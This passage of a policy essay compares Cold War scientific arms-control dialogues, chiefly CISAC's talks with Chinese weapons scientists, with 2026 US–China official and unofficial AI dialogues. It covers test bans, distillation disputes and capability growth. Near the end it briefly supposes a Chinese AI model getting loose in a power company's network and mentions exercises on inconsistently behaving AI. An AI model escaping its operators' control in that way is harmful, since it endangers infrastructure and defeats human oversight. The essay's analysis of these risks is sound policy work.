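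Fuller records could help settle the question, and minutes of at least one meeting exist. *Excerpts from the Minutes of the Meeting*, to which CISAC staff director Lynn Rusten contributed, covers an April 1986 session with the Soviet Academy.

### From a particle collider to arms control

When the NAS first proposed similar talks with China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences replied that it was a civilian institution and therefore the wrong partner. Panofsky found another route through his work in particle physics. He was advising the Chinese government on a collider in Beijing because T. D. Lee, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, had recommended him. Lee was a friend of Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons programme. In 1946 the Nationalist government had sent Lee and Zhu to the United States to learn how to make atomic bombs.

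On 23 May 1988 Panofsky met about 30 Chinese scientists and defence analysts at the institute that was building the collider. The only American with him was an undergraduate who took notes. The audience, which included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, first asked where CISAC got its money.

One participant pointed out that if the Chinese side took government funds, its members would not be speaking as independent scientists. Panofsky replied that he had met the same problem with the Soviet Union and that informal talks were still worth having if both sides could brief their governments. He criticised American nuclear doctrine during the seminar, but according to Wang, none of the Chinese speakers directly questioned any part of Chinese policy.

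Zhu had stayed away, so Lee arranged for Panofsky to have lunch with him the next day. Zhu mentioned the "political sensitivity" of setting up a Chinese committee but promised, "I will do my best." Lee also wrote to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who still had influence over defence policy, to vouch for Panofsky, noting that Panofsky had once come to work in Beijing only three months after heart surgery. Wang thinks the letter probably helped but cannot show that it did.

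A CISAC delegation returned for a formal meeting on 7 and 8 October 1988, this time with six Chinese specialists and an interpreter. At the closing banquet Panofsky gave Zhu a summary and noticed that he didn't seem interested in the details. Hu Side, one of the six, explained in 2012 that the team had reported to Zhu every night, and that Zhu had suggested what to ask and what opinions to express. Hu said Zhu had also obtained clearance for the dialogue from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military authority.

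The talks had substance despite this supervision. Hu told the Americans that he saw little value in limiting tests to 10 kilotons because the first stage of a hydrogen bomb usually yields less than that, so designers could continue their most important work. He preferred that the superpowers cut their tests to one, two or three a year. In private, the Americans heard that China's preconditions for joining arms control talks had "softened significantly". Zhu's close control probably made such remarks a better guide to official thinking than the views of six independent academics would have been.

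The meetings planned for the United States in 1989 or 1990 apparently never happened, most likely because the NAS interrupted its exchanges with China after the Tiananmen crackdown. The talks resumed in October 1991 in Irvine, California. That year China set up the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control (CSGAC) as CISAC's counterpart, with Zhu as chairman. The defence science commission where Zhu worked sponsored the group at first, and a nominally non-governmental peace association took over later. All CSGAC members were government employees.

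At Irvine, Zhu said that people had exaggerated the military significance of nuclear weapons, and he supported pledges not to use them first. Wang treats this as a notable change in a man who had spent his career making bombs. It is weaker evidence of a change than it looks, because China had already pledged no first use.

### What the treaties show

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and Panofsky believed that CISAC had probably helped. China had wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and the Americans had explained how poorly such projects had worked in the United States and the Soviet Union. Garwin counted China's signing of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 among the dialogue's important achievements.

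Wang thinks the talks may have had an influence but cautions that this is hard to judge because Chinese archives are closed and the talks were private. In one of his examples, He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had defended peaceful explosions, changed his mind but said he was persuaded by concerns about radioactive pollution, not by Panofsky's arguments. Wang also links China's concession on these explosions to both treaties, which were four years apart, so it is difficult to match the concession to any particular conversation.

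The Chinese weapons scientists also had a motive that had little to do with disarmament. Zhu's 1963 report to Premier Zhou Enlai, "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", argued that the superpowers had banned atmospheric tests after completing nearly all the ones they needed, and recommended that China learn to test underground more quickly. In 1986, after Deng Xiaoping overruled the weapons managers and ended atmospheric testing, Zhu and his colleagues expected a complete ban to follow and persuaded the government to speed up underground tests.

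They did the same in 1992, when the United States moved towards a complete ban. China used the two series of tests to perfect a neutron bomb and make warheads smaller. It carried out the last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium within hours.

The first of these series began two years before Panofsky's seminar, so CISAC cannot have inspired it. By the second, however, the Chinese scientists were using their knowledge of international arms control, some of it from the dialogue, to advise on both weapons and treaties. They may have concluded from the dialogue that a ban was coming and that China would have to accept it, which would have given China a reason to sign but also a reason to finish testing first. The timing fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Garwin's.

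There is firmer evidence that the dialogue helped create a profession. In September 1990, probably to prepare for Irvine, Zhu held a meeting to expand the staff working on arms control. He also helped establish arms control physics as a field in China and began training students in it. In 2008 the two groups published an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms, which is a modest achievement compared with a treaty but clearly came from the dialogue.

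### The Cox Report and the laboratories

Garwin also credits the dialogue with bringing Chinese and American nuclear laboratory and forensic experts together for the first time. This helped lead to the US–China Lab-to-Lab Program, in which American weapons laboratories supplied sensors, computers and software to help Chinese institutions track and protect nuclear material.

The programme ended in 1999, amid controversy over the case of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, and the congressional Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. The CISAC talks continued under two later chairmen. They may have survived partly because they involved no equipment or joint technical work, which gave critics less to attack.

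The damage to the laboratories' relationship lasted. The two governments cooperated on removing enriched nuclear fuel from Ghana in 2017. But according to a report in *Science* that year, which Wang cites, Beijing wanted Washington to apologize for the Cox Report and acknowledge that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial" before it would cooperate more broadly, and Congress refused.

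### Do the dialogues still meet?

The National Academies' web page for the *CISAC Security Dialogues* describes the talks with Russia and China as "in progress". The Russian agenda includes missile defence, space and cyber security. The Chinese talks have one strand with the nuclear weapons establishment and another with military cyber institutes. But the page is undated, and there appears to be no public record of a recent meeting in either series, so it is unclear whether the talks still take place.

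The Russian talks are more in doubt than the Chinese ones. TASS quoted Alexander Sergeev, who led the Russian Academy until 2022, as saying that the academy had frozen relations with most of its former partners, including the NAS. US policy does not forbid contact. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the rules the US government announced in 2022 restrict federally funded projects with Russian state institutions but let non-governmental organisations decide for themselves.

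Those rules could matter because CISAC no longer describes its funding as entirely private. The National Academy of Sciences says "public and private sponsors" fund the committee's activities but doesn't name them, so it is impossible to tell who pays for either dialogue.

Unofficial nuclear talks with China continue elsewhere. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and two Chinese partners held a dialogue on nuclear security outside Beijing in July 2026. According to NTI (2026), these dialogues have taken place several times since 2018, and strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject.

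## Which lessons have been drawn for AI dialogues, and do they carry over?

Unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese began in 2019, years before the two governments held official ones. By the end of 2026 the governments were talking too, so the unofficial groups had to offer something official contact did not.

### Official and unofficial talks in 2026

The US and Chinese governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official now at the think tank, calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, credits the meeting with the later agreement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). But the two presidents reached that agreement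 in Lima six months after the meeting, and unofficial groups had been meeting for five years by then, so credit is as hard to assign here as it was for CISAC.

Official talks then stopped for two years. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted it to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first session had taken place within the two countries' trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the session, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

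Two days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November and that the governments would open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent's plan for November was to share testing methods and create a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

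Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that AI should not be allowed to start a major military action on its own. Neither side had explained how this would work by 28 November, when *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered the pledge. The AI dialogue has met at least once, in September. There appears to be no public record of a separate November session, so the status of the second round is unclear.

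Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. One of them, between Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had held 14 rounds by February 2026. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for its early years, and the two teams met quietly in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

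According to CISS (2025), more than 30 people met in Dubai in November 2025 and discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". They also ran two scenario exercises, one on threats from non-state actors and the other on AI systems that behave inconsistently. The next round, in Munich, drew over 40 people and also covered biological security and alignment methods (CISS, 2026).

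There is no public sign that AI has become a separate subject in CISAC's dialogue with its Chinese counterparts, though the committee might seem a natural host for AI talks.

### The advice, and where it comes from

Few writers on AI dialogues cite the exchange agreements, Dartmouth or CISAC by name. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, comes closest in *From Geneva*. He says Washington and Moscow were at times able to meet to discuss their security interests, but he doesn't name a channel. The precedents he heard others cite at a UN conference in Geneva were institutions: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

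Most of the advice starts from present risks rather than Cold War precedent. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and finds overlapping concerns about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems. This is a reasonable way to draw up a first agenda, but two governments can publish similar concerns and still refuse to discuss them with each other.

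The Chinese experts whose views Concordia AI collected in May 2026 also want a narrow agenda. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and proposes technical exchanges on safety testing, scenario exercises, agreed terms and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the nuclear agreement to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed operating rules, but he thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

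Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asks for reciprocity, the principle on which the US and Soviet academies of sciences built their 1959 agreement. She wants China and the United States to exchange incident reports, testing methods and ways of detecting deepfakes, and says China would not accept being passively absorbed into rules written by Washington alone. Reciprocity may be harder to arrange for AI than it was for the academies, which could count person-months of visits. Testing methods have no comparable unit, and the side with weaker tests gains more from exchanging them.

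Little of this advice builds on the Cold War channels, so judging their usefulness requires comparing their practices with those of the AI dialogues.

### Privacy, and who gets the briefing

CISAC kept its talks private but briefed the US government. The Brookings–Tsinghua AI dialogue works in much the same way. Edelman says its value lies in exploring ideas "in a safe way where governments have total deniability". Officials can take up a proposal or ignore it. They have no time for the "100-hour dialogues" that outsiders can hold. The AI dialogue is somewhat more open than CISAC was, since CISS publishes the date, place and topics of the rounds.

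Deniability is weaker on the Chinese side because Tsinghua is a state university, and Americans are likely to take its experts' views as a guide to official thinking. CISAC's members took the views of Zhu Guangya's team the same way, and that did not ruin the nuclear talks.

A more serious problem is that briefing governments may not reach the people who make the decisions. In the 1980s governments owned the warheads, the test sites and the laboratories, so a scientist who persuaded a minister had reached someone who could stop a test. Edelman points out that AI is largely a private invention and that no state has a monopoly on it. The nearest equivalent of Richard Garwin or Hu Side today would be a senior researcher at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Companies decide what to train, which tests to run and when to release a model, and they are the first to learn of incidents.

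Inviting company researchers would bring in the missing knowledge, but they would find it harder to speak freely. Garwin could speak freely about a treaty because his employer, IBM, did not sell warheads. A researcher from an AI company would be discussing the employer's main product in front of a competitor, and keeping the meeting strictly private from outsiders would not help much with that.

The company's role also weakens Matthew Evangelista's argument that a centralised state can act quickly once outsiders reach the right person. China is still a centralised state, but Edelman has heard in Beijing that even the Chinese government cannot keep up with the technology, so persuading the right official there may no longer be enough.

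### Returning participants and a fast-moving subject

The Dartmouth task forces brought much the same people back year after year. This practice is already well established in AI dialogues, and Hass and Edelman speak from seven years of meetings with Tsinghua. Hass describes progress as "very jagged", with sudden improvement after rounds that seem to achieve nothing. If he is right, a sponsor who judged the dialogue on one or two rounds could easily end it too soon. However, he is defending a project he works on, and a dialogue that was making no progress at all would look the same during those unproductive rounds.

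Familiarity should matter most in an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, responds to the plan for an incident line, and its full title calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. An official who received a warning that a Chinese model had got loose in a power company's network would have to decide within hours whether to believe it. Xiao worries about this kind of case, in which one side mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Knowing the person who sent the warning would help, but only if that person was still in touch with the people who run the line.

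The difficulty is pace. About three years passed between Wolfgang Panofsky's first seminar in Beijing, in May 1988, and the founding of CSGAC in 1991. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, mostly on software work. If that rate held for three years:

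36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10 doublings, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

If AI models could handle one-hour tasks at the time of the first seminar, they would be handling tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, by the time their developers had a counterpart group to talk to. Participants in a new dialogue that moved at CISAC's speed would be preparing for obsolete systems.

This calculation counts less against dialogues that already exist. Part of CISAC's delay came from the break after Tiananmen, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group has already spent years getting acquainted. CISS dates the joint work to October 2019 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The group had held fourteen rounds by February 2026, or about one every six months. At METR's rate, the tasks AI can complete would become roughly three times as long between rounds.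 The Dubai and Munich rounds were only three months apart, less than one doubling time.

Some subjects also change faster than others. Human control of nuclear weapons was on the agenda in Lima in 2024 and in Dubai a year later, and the question had hardly changed. A list of tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models could be out of date by the next meeting. A stable core of participants suits slow-changing subjects, but fast-changing ones need people who have worked on current models, and retired officials lack that experience however well they know each other.

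### A shared science that is also the contest

Panofsky reached China's weapons scientists through his work on a particle collider, which told neither side much about the other's warheads.

AI researchers in the two countries also share a science, and the dialogues have started with its vocabulary. CISAC and CSGAC published their glossary of nuclear terms in 2008, two decades after their first meeting, whereas the Tsinghua and Brookings groups have spent much of their recent time on the meaning of "loss of control". Starting with vocabulary makes sense because two officials could misread each other's warnings if one used the phrase for a model that ignores its operator and the other for a model that criminals have stolen.

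But machine learning is also what the two countries are competing over. The same research can make a model both safer and more capable, often at the same time. A tester who finds a better way to draw out a model's dangerous abilities has usually found a better way to draw out its useful ones. A good set of test questions shows developers where a model is weak, so they can train it to improve. The collider had no such connection to warhead design. The short path from basic science to application would count in favor of restricting most AI research under the Corson panel's standards, although the United States is no longer the only source of much of that research.

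In 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, issued guidance on running AI dialogues and on topics unlikely to leak capabilities. Sorting topics by this risk is more useful than a general rule for or against technical talks. Agreed terms, formats for reporting incidents and the procedure for using an alert line give away very little, but a good deal could leak through the working details of a test for biological or cyber skills.

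By this standard, the governments' plan to share testing methods carries more risk than most of what CISS has reported from the unofficial talks. The size of the risk depends on what "methods" means. Each side could fairly safely describe which dangers it tests for and what result would stop a release, but sharing the test questions and software would be riskier. Treasury officials may be poorly placed to tell the difference.

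### One channel when others close

The NAS exempted its arms control talks when it suspended joint symposia over Andrei Sakharov's exile. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams similarly continued to meet about AI while official talks were frozen between May 2024 and May 2026, though they needed no exemption. Edelman attributes this to "mutual interest" in the absence of trust. Meeting in third countries with foundation money probably helped, because it left each government with less to cancel.

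Talks with European experts also provide a backup channel. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) covers four meetings that CISS held with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in 2024 and 2025. These meetings could preserve definitions and contacts if the American talks failed, but European experts cannot tell Beijing what an American company or the Pentagon would do.

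The official dialogue is more exposed to trade disputes. Its first session took place inside trade consultations, under the two men negotiating tariffs, so a breakdown over soybeans or chips could stop the AI talks too. The NAS could protect CISAC because it ran both CISAC, which was exempted from the suspension, and the programme that was suspended. No comparable body could protect the AI dialogue from the tariff dispute. The arrangement has held so far. The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips on the Monday of the Shenzhen summit week, and the two presidents still met that Thursday.

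The unofficial AI talks face a different risk, that they may not survive regular talks between the governments. So far they have only been tested by a period when the governments said little to each other about AI. The Dartmouth plenaries stopped after 1990 partly because direct contact between the leaders seemed to make them unnecessary. Donors and busy participants could decide the same about the AI talks, leaving no unofficial channel when the official one next closes.

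### Distillation and the case against talking

There are good reasons to be sceptical of AI dialogue with Beijing. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports the argument that Beijing has a record of dissembling in military and arms control talks and will use a dialogue on AI as cover for complaints about export controls. It accepts that this may be true, and notes that diplomats, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024. Hass recommends better preparation, with an agenda agreed before the talks. The 2026 dialogue has not obviously solved the problem of who attends. Economic officials led its first session, and trade talks are the easiest place to raise export controls. However, the new chip limits in November suggest that the dialogue had not won Beijing any leniency.

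The old fear of technology transfer has become sharper. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

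The importance of distillation is disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July.

Distillation is a poor argument against dialogues, however. A company that wants to copy a model needs its answers, millions of them if possible, and gets them through customer accounts, not from two days of discussion in Munich. The intelligence subpanel of 1982 found a similar pattern for Soviet visitors, though screening by federal officials was part of the reason. A meeting in Dubai requires no American visa, so the organisers have to do the screening themselves by choosing the topics and the participants.

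The accusations are more likely to do political damage. The Lab-to-Lab Program ended amid the controversy over the Cox Report, while CISAC's conversations continued. If AI follows that pattern, a scandal over copied models would threaten any exchange of testing software well before it threatened a discussion of terms.

Supporters also defend the talks on the sceptics' own terms, as a benefit to US security. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) cites former officials who say the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Americans on the Cold War academic exchanges likewise brought back useful intelligence on Soviet military technology. But publicising this benefit could reduce it, because Beijing can read the same article and tell its delegates to say less.

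The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, takes a middle position, favouring talks but no signed agreements. This advice concerns promises between governments rather than unofficial dialogues such as CISAC, which already worked in much this way. On such promises, the comparison with nuclear testing supports R Street's position. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and in 1986 American seismologists were able to set up instruments in Kazakhstan to detect one, but no instrument can show from outside whether a person or a program approved a strike. Unless the two governments find some way to check, each will have to trust the other to keep the Shenzhen pledge.

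That is a reason to be careful about signing, but it also gives the unofficial groups something to do. Sun's proposal for detailed operating rules on AI and nuclear weapons would require someone to work out what counts as human control, which decisions it covers and what evidence one military could show another without exposing its command system. Former officials and engineers could work on those questions without committing either government.
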